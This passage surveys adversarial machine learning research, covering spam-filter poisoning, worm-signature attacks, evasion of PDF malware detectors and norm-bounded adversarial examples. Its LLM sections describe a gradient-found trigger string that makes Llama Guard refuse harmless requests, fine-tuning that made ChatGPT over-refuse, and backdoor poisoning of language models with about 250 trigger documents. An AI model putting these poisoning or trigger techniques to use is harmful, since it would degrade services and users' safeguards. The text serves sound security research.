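The function g(t) is the share of the filter's errors at threshold t that are missed spam. The owner passes messages that score below the threshold where g is 0.05 and blocks those that score above the threshold where g is 0.95. Messages in between are labeled unsure. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which narrows the unsure range.

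With these thresholds, SpamBayes never blocked legitimate mail during a dictionary attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of that mail as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker supplied just 1% of the training messages. The user no longer loses mail but has to sort through nearly all the spam by hand, which serves a spammer who wants people to see his advertisements almost as well as disabling the filter would.

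### Worm detectors that block normal traffic

The same kind of attack can make a network's defences block legitimate users' requests. In *Paragraph*, Newsome and colleagues described the correlated outlier attack on the naive Bayes version of Polygraph, a system that learns worm signatures. The attacker picks several strings that occur together in one uncommon type of harmless request and includes a few of them in each copy of the worm. Polygraph learns that each of these strings indicates a worm, so a harmless request that contains the full set can look more suspicious than the worm itself.

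Suppose the attacker picks ten strings that occur together in 5% of harmless requests and puts three of them, chosen at random, in each copy of the worm. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm copies and 5% of harmless requests, so it multiplies a request's odds of being a worm by six. A harmless request with all ten strings gets a factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A worm copy gets only 6³, or 216, from its three strings. If the worm's essential features occur in one harmless request in 100,000, they multiply that by 100,000, for a total of about 22 million. The harmless request therefore scores almost three times as high as the worm.

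No threshold can then catch the worm without blocking these requests. Polygraph sets its threshold to keep false positives on its sample of normal traffic below a chosen limit. If blocking the affected requests would exceed that limit, Polygraph misses every copy of the worm; otherwise, it blocks the requests too. Collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help. An attacker who cares more about disruption can choose strings from the type of request he wants Polygraph to block.

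The attacker's main difficulty is guessing how often the strings occur in traffic he can't see. He can avoid the guesswork by inventing strings and sending them in harmless requests, so that they enter the sample of normal traffic. The Polygraph paper proposed taking that sample from old traffic, recorded before an attacker was likely to know of the flaw his worm would exploit, but he can plant the strings before he has found a flaw.

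Newsome and colleagues thought a similar attack could work on spam filters. A spammer could use the jargon of a profession or phrases from job offers, because few people would risk losing messages that contain them. They analysed mathematically when the attack would succeed but, as Nelson and colleagues pointed out, did not try it on a working system.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, attacked the signature generator Autograph. Autograph looks for computers that behave as if infected by a worm, for instance by scanning the network, and derives blocking rules from the traffic they send. The attacker scans the network to attract suspicion, then sends packets that resemble ordinary requests to the service he wants to disrupt. Autograph creates a rule that blocks those packets, along with requests from real users.

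This attack depends on mislabelling, unlike the correlated outlier attack, because Autograph treats everything from a suspicious computer as evidence of a worm. An obvious defence against allergy attacks is to check each new rule against a collection of normal traffic and discard any rule that would block that traffic. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok presented two attacks that this check can't stop if normal traffic has certain characteristics, which they considered common in practice.

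### One crafted training example

The dictionary attack exploits how SpamBayes counts words. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gave a more general method, which calculates what a harmful training example should look like. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them. Only the examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side determine the boundary, so a single badly placed example can move it a long way.

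The attacker wants to increase the SVM's errors in general. He measures his progress on a separate set of examples by the hinge loss:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

Here f(x) is the SVM's score for an example x, and y is its correct label, either +1 or −1. An example adds to L if the SVM gets it wrong, or gets it right by too small a margin. Unlike the number of errors, L changes gradually as the boundary moves, so the attacker can tell whether a small change is helping.

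Biggio and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. To attack a classifier that distinguishes 7s from 1s, the attacker proceeds like this:

1. He copies an image of a 7, labels it as a 1 and adds it to the training data.
2. He calculates how a small change to each pixel would move the boundary after retraining, and how this would affect L.
3. He changes the image slightly in the direction that increases L the most, and updates the SVM.
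4. He repeats the last two steps until L stops increasing by a worthwhile amount.

The steps must be small because the calculation assumes that the same examples still determine the boundary after each step. In the resulting image, the stem of the 7 was straighter, which made it look more like a 1.

With 100 training images, one such example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the illustrated runs, much more than the mislabelled image did before it was altered. Further examples increased the error steadily, although results varied a lot between runs because the training sets were so small.

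One example in 101 is about 1% of the training data, the same share as in the dictionary attack, but this attacker has much more power. He is assumed to know all the training data, although similar data would also work, and he chooses the label. Biggio and colleagues called control of the labels an important practical limitation, since the users of a spam filter decide what counts as spam. They also pointed out that an image's pixels are the features the SVM uses, so an attacker can produce any example he calculates. A spammer would still have to write an email with the right features.

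### Attacks on a finished classifier

These attacks all require some influence over training. Biggio and Roli left the cell in their table for availability attacks without such influence empty. Researchers have since built sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and computing time as possible. These inputs disrupt the service without necessarily causing misclassifications.

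Safety filters for language models, which block requests they classify as harmful, are a closer parallel to the spam filter that blocks real mail. Most research on attacking them concerns jailbreaks, which get harmful requests through. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied the reverse attack, which makes a filter block harmless requests.

Their attacker adds a short string to the victim's prompt template, the standard text that an application attaches to each request. A program finds the string by starting with an openly harmful prompt that triggers the filter. It then repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of the prompt, using the filter's gradients to choose replacements that make a refusal more likely. It also favours strings that are short and don't resemble harmful text, so that someone reading the template is less likely to notice them. The result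 can be a meaningless string like "buffs bombkup deton it".

Zhang and colleagues used strings of about 30 characters to make Llama Guard 3, a filter whose parameters are public, block more than 97% of harmless requests, including programming questions, mathematics problems and reading comprehension tasks. They also described an attack for models whose parameters are secret, which changes whole words and relies on the model's responses. In a separate poisoning attack, ChatGPT refused 78% of harmless requests after training on 20 examples of harmless requests followed by refusals.

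The attack's weak point is getting the string into the template. Zhang and colleagues suggested exploiting a software flaw that lets the attacker edit files on the victim's computer, or offering a malicious template for download. But an attacker who can edit the victim's files has many other ways to cause trouble, and Barreno and colleagues suspected the same was true of exploratory availability attacks in general. Zhang and colleagues answered that changing the template is harder to notice than shutting the program down.

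The attack would be more practical against an AI agent that reads emails or web pages, if the safety filter checks that text along with the user's request. Anyone who can email the agent could then include the string. The owner would be tempted to switch off the safety filter, like a user whose spam filter blocks real mail, and doing so would also let harmful requests through.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

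The SpamBayes studies measured the attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. This measure makes large language models look hard to poison, because 1% of their training text is more than most attackers could write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

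They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

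With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

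The number of hostile items is similar to the 101 messages in the dictionary attack, but their share of the training data is thousands of times smaller. The difference is far greater by quantity of text, because the dictionary attacker supplied most of the words in the training text.

The dictionary attack, however, makes a filter misclassify ordinary mail, whereas the poisoned language model works normally until the trigger appears in its input. To deny service to a particular user, the attacker also has to get the trigger into that user's input, which again raises the problem with the prompt template.

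This difference may also help to explain the numbers. In SpamBayes, a word that occurs only in the attacker's messages has P(w) = 1 however much other mail there is. With the values of s and x used earlier, ten attack messages give it a score of 0.95 whether the inbox holds 1,000 messages or a million. But if 5% of legitimate messages contain a word, the number of attack messages needed to shift its score grows in proportion to the inbox. It therefore makes sense to measure a dictionary attack as a percentage of the inbox, but to count the attack messages when a trigger never occurs in clean data.

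A language model doesn't score words this way, so the parallel is only suggestive. Souly and colleagues noted that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

They found the same pattern when they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to explain why. Their largest model was also much smaller than leading commercial models, so the number of poisoned examples needed might change at greater scale.

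RONI would be of little use against this attack. Testing each document by training the model with and without it would take far too much computation, and removing one of 250 poisoned documents would probably make no visible difference. The test would also have to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

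## How a limit on distance replaced the attacker's costs

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, every change to a message has a cost, and the spammer gives up when the cost exceeds his profit. In most later work on image classifiers, the attacker has no such costs but can only make changes up to a fixed size. Biggio and Roli trace this attacker to two separate groups: security researchers, who replaced costs with limits while studying spam and malware, and researchers trying to understand deep networks, who began measuring how small a change could alter a label.

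### Deleting up to K features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) wanted classifiers that keep working when some of their features disappear, as when spammers stop using a telltale word or a camera loses a few pixels to a hardware fault. They modeled both cases as an opponent who sets K features of each example to zero and always picks the deletions that do the most harm.

For a linear classifier with weights w, an example x and a correct label y of +1 or −1, the loss under the worst deletions is

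worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + s)

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions that single features make towards the correct answer. Suppose four words contribute 1.5, 1.2, 0.3 and −1.0 to a spam's score, for a total of 2.0. With K = 1, the opponent deletes the first word and the score falls to 0.5. With K = 2, he also deletes the second, the score falls to −0.7, and the filter passes the message. Training chooses the weights that keep this worst-case loss low, which discourages the classifier from relying on a few words.

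Globerson and Roweis replaced the costs in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model with K, a limit on how many words the opponent can delete. They needed some limit because an opponent who could delete everything would leave the classifier no data. Their opponent has no commercial motive and deletes words from legitimate mail as readily as from spam, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' spammer could not alter legitimate mail.

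The tests deleted features at random, which made them milder than the theory. On pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, the new classifier lost less accuracy than an ordinary SVM as more pixels went missing. On one author's mail, it did better than the SVM with up to 20 words deleted. Beyond that, neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class. The experiments support using the method against missing data, but they don't show how it would fare against a spammer who chose which words to drop.

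### Malicious PDFs and the belief in nonlinear classifiers

By 2013, many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion, because the effect of each feature depends on the others. An attacker facing a linear classifier can rank the features once and add the best ones, since a feature such as a word counts the same wherever it appears.

*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) offered evidence for this belief. Their detector examined how the objects inside a PDF file are arranged. The nonlinear version, an SVM that compares each file with its training examples, caught 38,163 of 38,207 malicious files and flagged 10 of 90,834 harmless ones.

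They then tried to evade it. They assumed the attacker knows the whole model and can add content to a malicious file, but cannot remove any without risking breaking the exploit. Adding one feature to a real malicious file was enough to fool a decision tree. But against the nonlinear SVM, their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. According to Biggio and Roli, they admitted they had no rigorous explanation for this "surprising robustness" and suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert.

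Biggio and Roli objected that the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure said little about a better one. The better one appeared the same year, and Šrndić and Laskov were among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, followed the slope of the classifier's own score. If g(x) is the score, with malicious inputs above zero, and x⁰ is the original file, the attacker solves

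minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max is the largest distance allowed. The procedure is short:

1. Calculate how a small change to each feature would affect the score of the current file.
2. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the file is now too far from the original, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

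The attacker can handle the nonlinearity by recalculating the slope at every step, because each step requires knowing only how each feature affects the classifier's output for the current version of the file.

Lowd and Meek's spammer stopped as soon as a message passed. Biggio and colleagues' attacker changes a file as much as the distance limit allows, because the classifier's owner could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that barely passes. They still tied the limit to the attacker's circumstances, writing that it should reflect his effort or costs. Their example was a spammer who can alter only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

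In their PDF experiment, the features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the distance was the number of keywords added. A separate constraint, x ≥ x⁰, prevented any count from falling. They trained each classifier on 500 files and set it to flag 0.5% of harmless ones. The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 keywords were added, most of which were "/Linearized". The nonlinear SVM's detection rate fell more slowly, but it also missed more files as the limit rose to 50.

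A neural network at first seemed much more robust because its score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left the attacker no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate files, and the attack began to work. As with the 0.025% figure, the apparent robustness came from a weakness in the attack. An attacker who had to train a substitute classifier on 100 files did only slightly worse than one who knew the real model.

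*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this experiment with first showing that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to evasion. The experiment used a different detector from the one that had seemed robust, so it refuted the general belief more directly than it refuted the original result. Šrndić and Laskov soon changed their minds too. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, they attacked PDFrate, a detector already in use, and its accuracy dropped substantially even under simple attacks.

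In the 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues also gave what they called a toy example, altering a handwritten 3 until an SVM classified it as a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, about enough to turn 20 black pixels white. Biggio and Roli later called these the first such digit examples against nonlinear classifiers, but the 2013 paper describes the SVM as linear.

For the PDFs, the distance counted the additions the attacker had to make, and the add-only rule kept the exploit intact. The digit has no exploit to preserve and changing its pixels takes no effort, but the formula works equally well because it doesn't depend on what the attacker wants.

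### The smallest change that alters a label

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published a similar calculation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but they wanted to know what deep networks had learned and didn't define an attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team looked for the smallest changes that would make a network misclassify a picture, expecting to see a different background or an altered object. Instead, they found changes that people could hardly see.

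For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the change r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel staying between 0 and 1

where f is the network's answer and ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line distance between the two images. An exact solution is hard to find, so they minimised c·|r| plus the network's loss for label l, and searched for a value of c that gave a small change with the right result.

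Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. This is close to Dalvi and colleagues' minimum cost camouflage, with distance in place of cost. Szegedy and colleagues set no limit on the distance, which was what they wanted to measure. A small distance surprised them because they had assumed that a tiny change to a picture would not alter its label.

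On AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of 256 grey levels. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, yet the networks still labelled about half of them correctly.

Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data. Digits altered to fool a network trained on one half of the data caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

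The Berkeley taxonomy of attacks had no notion of a minimal perturbation, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, but Lowd and Meek had already looked for the lowest-cost successful change to a spam message. Serban, Poll and Visser also observe that earlier researchers attacked security systems, such as spam filters, while later ones asked whether any application of machine learning is secure. Those applications include systems with no obvious attacker, for which nobody could specify a cost function.

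### One step within a fixed budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reversed the problem by fixing the size of the change and looking for the change that did the most damage, as Biggio and colleagues had done the year before. The limit on size is now usually called the perturbation budget, or ε.

A norm is a mathematical measure of size, and the choice of norm decides which changes fit the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* developed attacks for three common measures. Here they are for two changes to an image with 784 pixels:

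| Change | Pixels changed (L₀) | Straight-line distance (L₂) | Largest change to any pixel (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Goodfellow and colleagues used L∞. With a limit of 0.1, their attacker can make the second change but not the first. Spam researchers who counted altered words were using L₀, under which the first change is smaller than the second.

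Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the change η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a network with parameters θ on an image x with correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by exactly ε in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the attack's success to the number of pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε · m · n. If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the shift is about 0.8 for an image with 784 pixels. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values and the same average weight, it is about 150. No pixel value changes by more than 0.01 in either case. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

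"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" first justified ε, the limit on how much each pixel may change, by the precision of the image. If a camera stores only 256 levels of brightness, a classifier should not react to differences that the camera would discard. For handwritten digits, however, the paper used an ε of 0.25, or about 64 levels, because the pixels are essentially either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. Neither justification is based on the attacker's costs.

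Within this limit, the attack made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Because each attack took little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new altered images throughout training, which reduced the error rate on such images to 17.9%. Szegedy and colleagues had also trained on altered images, but their slower search meant that this took a lot of computation.

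### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as one problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and L is the network's loss. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change to each image that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing the parameters θ that keep the resulting loss low. Globerson and Roweis had used the same structure, but their attacker made K deletions instead of choosing a change from S. Mądry and colleagues traced the structure further back, to the statistician Abraham Wald.

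In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017), Madry and colleagues chose the L∞ ball for S, the set of changes an attacker may make to an image. This ball contains all the changes that move no pixel by more than ε. They intended it to capture which images look alike to people, and they called better measures of similarity an important direction for future research. They also called S an "attack model" and promised a security guarantee. They thus defined what an attacker can do by the size of the perturbation, which Szegedy and colleagues had measured to understand networks.

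To solve the inner problem, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step several times. After each step, if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, PGD resets it to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel starts at 0.40 and ε is 0.1, for example, any value above 0.50 becomes 0.50. Biggio and colleagues had used the same procedure on PDFs, with a different distance measure. Biggio and Roli list it among the ideas that deep learning researchers rediscovered.

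Mądry and colleagues' best network classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46%.

A low worst-case loss guarantees that no change within S will fool the network, but PGD may not find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got very similar losses every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

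### The objectives of 2004 and 2017 compared

The spammer of 2004 chooses a strategy A that maximises

Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The attacker of 2017 takes each image and chooses the δ in S that maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y)

| | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain | A set payoff for each spam that gets through | The network's own loss |
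| Cost of a change | A sum of prices, one for each changed feature | Nothing within the limit |
| When the attacker gives up | When a disguise costs more than delivery is worth | Never |
| Inputs he can change | Malicious ones only | All of them |
| Defender's errors | Different penalties for missed spam and blocked mail | The same loss function for every class |
| Who moves last | The defender, who knows how the spammer disguised his mail | The attacker, who knows the finished network |

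The newer defender has the harder task in the last row, because his network has to withstand attacks designed for the network itself.

A limit on distance can still be written as a cost:

W(x, x′) = 0 if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and infinity otherwise

With this cost in the 2004 formula, the spammer uses any disguise within the limit that gets his message through. Whether delivery is worth 20 or 0.20 no longer affects his choice, because the disguise has zero cost.

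Dalvi and colleagues had considered something similar in their theorem about equilibria, where changing x into x′ costs either 1 or infinity. If delivery is worth more than 1, a spammer with these costs also uses any permitted change that gets the message past the filter. But they didn't specify which changes are possible, so their version could permit any mimicry attack that still works, whereas the norm ball permits changes based only on their size.

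A limit on distance changes the attacker's choices in the earlier example, where a message must lose 3.0 points. Words A, B, C and D lower the score by 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. A spammer whose costs depend on the number of letters adds B, C and D, at a cost of 1.1, or does nothing if delivery is worth less than that. An attacker with a limit of two words adds A and B, regardless of their length or how little he would earn. With a limit of four, he adds all four because he wants the largest possible error. With a limit of one, he fails, even if delivery is worth more than the cost of adding hundreds of words.

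### What dropped out

In the 2004 model, a filter's owner could deter attackers by making evasion unprofitable, for instance by using features that are expensive to change. The 2017 objective assumes that the attacker will use any perturbation in the allowed set S, whatever the expense, so raising the attacker's costs does not help the defender unless it also shrinks S.

Treating all errors alike can also hide large differences between classifiers. Suppose two filters each classify 200 messages under attack. One misses 10 spams and the other blocks 10 legitimate messages, so both are 95% accurate. If a correct verdict scores 1, a missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10, as in one of Dalvi and colleagues' experiments, the first filter scores 180 and the second 90.

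The min-max formula doesn't require these simplifications. Mądry and colleagues defined S, the set of allowed perturbations, separately for each input, so a modeller could allow no changes to legitimate mail. A modeller could also weight the loss by class. These distinctions disappeared because researchers used the same norm ball and the same loss for every image.

Three other omissions are losses only in comparison with the wider early literature, since Dalvi and colleagues' formula lacked them too.

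The first is the attacker's choice of a starting input. Unlike an indiscriminate spammer, the 2017 attacker has to start from each test image in turn, and the result is averaged over all of them. An accuracy of 46% under attack therefore means that an attacker who needs to succeed on only one image, no matter which, has more than half of the test set to choose from.

The attacker in this game also has no influence on training. The defender trains on altered images, but he makes them himself from clean data with correct labels. The game therefore excludes attackers who plant training examples, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

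The attacker also cannot aim to make the classifier unusable. The loss counts harmless inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but only after the attacker has altered them. By contrast, the availability attacks on SpamBayes made the filter block messages that nobody had altered.

### What the new attacker added

The 2017 attacker can start from any class and aim for any other. The model of Dalvi and colleagues required one class of malicious inputs, whose senders wanted them classified as innocent. A program that reads digits or recognises animals has no such class, so its designers could not use the older model to test it. With a norm ball, they can test any classifier whose inputs are numbers, without first deciding who would attack it or why.

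With a limit on distance, a program can also decide whether an attack has succeeded. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If the original image is a 3, every image within ε of it counts as a 3, and any other answer from the network is an error. With a disguised intrusion, by contrast, somebody has to check that it still breaks into the server.

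This automatic check makes it practical to attack a network at every step of its training and to compare two defences on thousands of images. It relies on the budget being small enough for the copied label to stay correct. Globerson and Roweis had already published pictures in which an opponent deleted 50 pixels from a handwritten 5, choosing the ones that best distinguished it from a 3. The result looked very much like a 3, so the label "5" might no longer have been correct.

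## Reasons given for the norm-bounded attacker

A limit on distance makes an attack easy to define but leaves out much of what an attacker could do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, their slides for a 2018 talk, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner compared two definitions of an adversarial example. They called the broad definition, any input crafted to fool a neural network, correct but hard to formalise. They called the narrow one, a misclassified input within a distance ε of a given input, incomplete but easy to formalise.

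Researchers have given at least six reasons for working with the narrow definition. Some appear in the papers that adopted it, by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 and Mądry and colleagues in 2017. The main later accounts are Goodfellow's 2018 keynote lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*; a 2018 critique by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*; and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, from 2019. Goodfellow was an author of all of these except the 2017 paper, so the later accounts are partly his own recollections, given after he knew how the research had turned out.

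| Reason | Papers of 2013 to 2017 | Accounts of 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A program can copy the correct label | Yes, in 2013 and 2014 | Yes |
| Solving a simple problem might solve harder ones | No | Yes |
| People cannot see the change | A surprise in 2013, a criterion in 2017 | Disputed |
| A model that fails on small changes will fail on larger ones | A hint in 2017 | Yes |
| Computers can find attacks and proofs | Yes, in 2014 and 2017 | Yes, with reservations |
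| Different papers' results are comparable | Partly, in 2017 | Yes |

Automatic labelling is the best-documented reason. It was there from the start, and Goodfellow still emphasised it in 2018. Ease of computation is the second best documented. The evidence for the hope of solving harder problems comes from what Goodfellow and his co-authors wrote four years later.

### Copying the correct label

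A program can correctly label an altered picture by reusing the original's label only if the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that tiny alterations don't change it, and Goodfellow and colleagues assumed the same for problems with well-separated classes.

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow explained that asking people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. He would have liked to test classifiers on every possible input, so he wanted ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation, to be as large as possible without changing the image's class. On this view, ε marks how far an image can be changed while researchers can still trust the label copied from the original. It does not describe an attacker's abilities.

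Whether the copied label is right depends on the norm. Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of handwritten digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. He compared these pairs with a 4 to which he had added random noise:

| Images compared | Pixels that differ (L₀) | Straight-line distance (L₂) | Largest difference in any pixel (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7, the closest pair by L₀ | 63 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
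| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by L₂ | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the closest pair by L∞ | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An L₂ limit of 4.8 would allow the noise, but it would also let an attacker turn one of these 4s into a genuine 9 while the test still counted "4" as the correct answer. An L∞ limit of 0.3 allows the noise and excludes every such swap, since even the easiest one needs an L∞ change of 0.76. Goodfellow added that L₀ does better in other examples, and that he mainly wanted to discourage the use of L₂.

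Even an L∞ limit is meaningful only if it is small enough. Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same shade of grey. An earlier defence had reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7, but the best attack at that limit would reduce any classifier to guessing, so the result showed only that the attack used in the test was weak.

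For spam, the distance between two messages is a poor guide to whether they share a label. A message with 100 extra innocent words is still spam, while changing one character in its web address may break the link and make the advertisement useless to the spammer. Goodfellow himself limited the case for L∞ mainly to object recognition in images. For malware, he wanted tests based on changes that preserve what the program does.

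### A simple problem to solve first

Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm-bounded attacker as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution, they hoped, would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow compared it to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it is convenient. He had hoped that a simple method, perhaps a Bayesian neural network, would work both on the inputs he could label and on those he couldn't.

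The 2014 paper contains no such plan. It presents training on altered images largely as a way to improve accuracy on unaltered ones. This training cut the error rate on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reduced it to an average of 0.78%. That aim is compatible with the later account, since neither involves an attacker with anything to gain, but it doesn't confirm that account.

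The plan also depended on researchers not training for the test itself. Adversarial training uses the same norm ball for training and evaluation, so a good score may not mean much outside the ball. Goodfellow called it disappointing that the best defences had come from optimising the measure directly and did not generalise beyond it. He still had some hope for methods not aimed at the ball, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to be less confident in its predictions.

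A toy problem can be worth studying even if no attacker faces it. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019), a post for a general audience, separates this justification from the claim that a problem models a real threat, a distinction outsiders often miss. Mądry and colleagues introduced their problem with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, and offered a security guarantee; they did not describe it as a toy. The toy-problem justification may explain why Goodfellow's group adopted the norm bound, but not why Mądry's did.

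### Changes that people cannot see

Many papers on defences treat small changes as a form of stealth, on the reasoning that nobody will stop an attacker whose changes to a picture can't be seen. Gilmer and colleagues quoted one paper that described its attack as "quasi-imperceptible to a human", and found similar language in many others.

The papers that introduced the limit on perturbation size did not explain why an attacker would need to stay within it. Szegedy and colleagues found the errors surprising because the changes were invisible. Mądry and colleagues chose their limit to capture which pictures look alike. In 2018, Goodfellow called it a common misconception that researchers want changes small enough to be invisible. He wanted to judge classifiers by whether their answers are correct, since people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions.

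These views lead to different values of ε. An invisible change requires a tiny ε, such as the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used for a photograph in 2014. ε can be much larger if a digit only has to remain recognisable. The same paper used 0.25 for handwritten digits, which produces a change that people can see.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. Few people would notice, but wherever a black area meets a white one, some pixels change from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is then 1, more than three times the limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for digits. Two altered pictures at the same L₂ distance from the original can also look very different, one almost untouched and the other obviously damaged. How much people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have reason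 to be suspicious.

Stealth is therefore the weakest of the six reasons, even if we assume attackers need it. One reader, commenting on *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*, raised the possibility that researchers present a research puzzle as a practical threat because they think they must do so to get published.

### A test that every secure model must pass

A model that a tiny change can fool will presumably also fail against an attacker who can make larger changes. Mądry and colleagues hinted at this in 2017, when they called robustness against well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" to full resistance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which Mądry co-wrote, argues explicitly that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too, although resisting such changes doesn't imply resisting realistic attackers.

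The logic is simple if the realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded one can. Let S be the changes within the norm ball and T the changes available to the realistic attacker. If T contains all of S, then

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in T of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the model's loss on the altered input. Any change that works in S is also in T, so the realistic attacker can use it.

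Someone who uploads a picture as a file can set every pixel, so he can plausibly produce every image in the norm ball. For other kinds of input, the attacker may not have that freedom. The attacker on the PDF detector could add keywords but not remove them, so a norm ball around the keyword counts includes files that he couldn't produce. A detector might fail on one of those files and still be safe from him. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* acknowledged part of this problem, noting that most research assumes direct access to a model's input features, which can be hard to get for malware or language.

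The attacker must also know enough to find the harmful change, and must gain something from the resulting error. In the usual test, the attacker has the model's parameters and every wrong label counts as a success. A spam filter could fail this test because a small change makes it block a legitimate message, even though most spammers have no reason to want that.

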